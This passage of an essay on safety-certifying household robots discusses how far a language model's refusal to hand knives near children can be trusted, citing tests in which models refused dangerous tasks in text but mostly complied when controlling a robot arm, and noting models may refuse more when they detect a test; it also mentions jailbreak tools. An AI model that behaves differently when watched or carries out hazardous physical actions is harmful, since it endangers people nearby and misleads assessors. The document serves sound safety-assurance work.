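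Designers could avoid having the robot judge people by letting it release knives only into a holder out of children's reach. This would be sensible for many families, but it would make the robot useless to an adult in a wheelchair who can't reach the holder either and bought the robot to hand them things they can't reach.

The model still has to recognise knives and children that the sensors miss, and foresee what a request will lead to. Recent tests suggest that current models do both badly. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models five dangerous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text. When the same models used camera images to control a simulated two-armed robot by commanding the position of its grippers, they refused 19%. Six of the models, controlling the real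 robot in the same way, refused 18% of 612 trials.

Missing information doesn't explain the drop, because the simulated robot's model still refused only 18% of the time when the researchers told it what the objects were. In the 174 real trials where the robot went along with the burner request, the models never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although they cite these dangers in text. Two models also failed at recognition, describing a baby doll as a bag in a task where the robot had to stab "the thing that's not the bread". A robot that made this mistake with a child couldn't apply the knife rule, even if its model had learned the rule.

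### What an assessor would need for the judged part

The table lists what an assessor would need before certifying the part of the knife rule that remains with the model.

| Requirement | For the knife rule | Does a method exist today? |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition of demand and safe state | Which objects and people count, and where the knife goes after a refusal | Yes, although nobody can list every indirect request |
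| Verified inputs | Contents of the gripper, and the height and position of people | Yes for measured values, but not for reliably recognising a child |
| Targets for missed and false refusals | The highest acceptable rate of each | Partly: standards limit dangerous failures but set no rate for false refusals |
| Diverse checks | A height sensor as well as the model | Yes for sensors, but there is no agreed measure of independence between models |
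| Representative and hostile tests | Real household requests, and people who try to talk the robot round | Partly |
| Control of model updates | A fixed version, with all tests repeated after a change | Yes, if the robot maker controls the model |
| Monitoring in service | A record of every time a blade comes near a short person | Yes for measured events, but not for indirect harm |
| Assessors competent in both fields | Someone who can judge both the circuit and the test data | There seems to be no established qualification |

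The safe state depends on why the robot refuses. Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes between the withdrawal of a robot's authorisation and a fault or hazard, and notes that a safe action can still be unauthorised. If a parent cancels a request while the robot is carrying a knife to the counter, it can probably finish the movement. If a child runs up to it, the robot has to move the blade away from her, because freezing could leave it at the height of her face. The specification therefore needs a separate exit for each case. He also recommends documenting who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

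The target for missed refusals should account for how many robots use the same model. Suppose each robot receives one request a year that would put a knife in a small child's hand. At SIL 1, the robot could comply with almost one in ten of these requests, and testers could support that claim with about 30 representative requests, all refused. But if 100,000 homes had such a robot, SIL 1 would allow up to 10,000 wrong hand-overs a year. Limiting them to one a year across all the homes would mean the model could comply with at most one such request in 100,000, and testers would need about 300,000 representative requests, all refused, to support that claim.

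The false refusal rate needs its own target. At a rate of 2%, a family that asks for a knife 1,000 times a year would get 20 wrongful refusals and one correct one. They would soon learn to word requests so that the robot complies.

Testers already have tools for hostile inputs, such as RoboPAIR. These can show that an attack works, but not how many others would. There are fewer tools for representative tests. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* used only one wording for each task. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, finds that safety benchmarks have not kept pace with the models' capabilities. Testers have to run any test set on the complete robot, because a refusal in text is weak evidence of what the arm will do.

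Two language models often make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weak check on the first. Kim and colleagues note that models from different companies may have training data in common, and call for measures of how likely two models are to fail together. Until such measures exist, an assessor should prefer a check that works on a different principle, such as a height sensor, which can mistake a child on a chair for an adult but will not fail for the same reason as the model.

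Keeping the measured limits outside the model also reduces retesting when the supplier replaces the model. The evidence for the height sensor and the gripper lock remains valid as long as the new model can't alter the sensor or the lock, so testers need to repeat only the tests of the complete robot and of the model's own refusals.

Monitoring requires a record that doesn't depend on the model. If the model mistakes a child for a bag, its log will show an ordinary delivery. A separate log of blade position and people's height would show that a child was near the blade. It would miss a case where the robot left a knife on a chair and a child found it an hour later.

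Finding a suitable assessor may be harder than it appears from the table. A functional safety engineer may not notice that 3,000 test requests are only variations of 30 requests, and a machine learning specialist may not ask whether two sensors share a power supply. For now, the practical solution is to appoint both and have each sign the result.

### A safety case for the knife rule

Someone then has to combine this evidence into a single judgement. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by something an assessor can check, such as a test report.

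UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), known as UL 4600, requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It doesn't cover household robots but could serve as a model for them. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, so a developer could satisfy every item and still have a weak case. According to *What Is UL 4600?*, a guide from the software vendor Perforce, the standard also includes safety performance indicators. For the knife rule, an indicator could be how many times a month a blade comes within a metre of a short person.

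UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* explains that developers show conformance with ANSI/UL 4600 through both self-assessment and independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors, the independent assessor may work for the developer's company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. This division would be risky for a refusal, since the developers may share an optimistic view of their model. An outside assessor should therefore examine the substance too.

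The best-known guidance for learned components is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provides reusable patterns for the safety argument and a process for producing the evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a system that brakes a car for pedestrians, and reports that AMLAS's six stages produce 34 pieces of evidence. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) extends the use of patterns to cars in which one model handles images, language and driving.

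A safety case for the knife rule might look like this:

```
The robot does not give a small child access to a knife
├─ 1. The hazard analysis covers the ways this could happen
├─ 2. The robot detects that it is holding a knife
├─ 3. The robot detects a small child nearby
├─ 4. The gripper cannot release a knife near a detected child
├─ 5. After a refusal, the robot returns the knife to its holder
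└─ 6. The language model refuses dangerous requests that
      claims 2 to 4 do not cover                  [WEAKEST CLAIM]
```

Claims 4 and 5 concern fixed software and hardware, so fault analysis, reliability calculations and physical tests can support them. Claim 2 is almost as strong if every knife in the house comes from a holder with switches. Claim 3 needs the height sensor, and probably also a detector trained to recognise children. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS applies to *offline supervised learning*, in which developers train a component on labelled examples before it enters service, so it suits such a detector.

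Claim 6 has to cover requests such as "leave it where Tim can get it". AMLAS offers little help with these because its safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness, and so depend on someone being able to label the right answer for each input. The robot maker also usually can't audit the model's training data, and the available tests are small.

As long as the argument depends on claim 6, it can't be stronger than that claim. The maker could remove the need for claim 6 by restricting the robot, for example by having it release knives only into the holder. Otherwise the safety case has to state that an untested kind of request could lead the robot to put a knife within a child's reach, and someone has to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

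### Whether an uncertified refusal deserves credit

Some engineers would not claim any integrity level for a language model. Existing machinery standards give them some support. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the ExamAI project, notes that these standards do not consider machine-learned software for safety functions. It proposes replacing the simple rules for choosing a SIL and its matching measures with a case-by-case argument that the chosen measures are sufficient. TR 5469's grid leads to a similar result, since it lists no adequate methods for a Class III model that people rely on.

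The test results also make the risk reduction hard to quantify. A model that refuses a share r of unsafe requests reduces the risk by a factor of 1 / (1 − r), and SIL 1 requires a factor of more than ten.

| Test | Unsafe requests refused | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests to RoboGuard's robot, without the checker | 98.75% | 80 |
| Five dangerous tasks, in text | 73% | 3.7 |
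| The same kind of tasks, on a real robot with gripper control | 18% | 1.2 |

The highest refusal rate comes from requests that mostly made the harm obvious, such as finding the most harmful place for a bomb. The lowest comes mainly from requests that sounded ordinary, like those a furnace operator or a parent would make. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused all the dangerous tasks in text but never refused when it controlled the real robot. Even the low rates may overstate how often models refuse in everyday use, because Sun and colleagues note that models may refuse more often when they detect a test.

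Other engineers would object that a refusal can prevent injuries without a certificate. When the real robot was told to stab the doll, it refused in 70 of 118 trials, and no conventional safeguard in the experiment would have interpreted the request. A human home help has no integrity level either, yet parents reasonably expect one to keep knives away from children. Giving refusals no credit could also discourage robot makers from improving them, because the improvements would not help with certification.

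This argument is a good reason to keep the refusal switched on, but a weaker reason to include it in the risk calculation, because people change their behaviour when they trust a safeguard. If the robot refuses 18% of dangerous requests, but its owners become careless and make 22% more of them, it carries out about as many dangerous actions as it would without the refusal. A home help might make the same mistakes, but a robot's misjudgement can be repeated in 100,000 homes.

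An assessor can give the refusal credit in the safety case without quantifying that credit. The safety case can list the refusal as an additional measure, report its measured rates on the complete robot, and require the maker to repeat the tests after every update. The risk would still have to be acceptable even if the model never refused. The light-curtain rule easily meets that condition because a safety controller enforces it. A robot that hands knives to adults in a home with small children would not meet it today unless measured limits covered nearly all the ways a child could get the knife.
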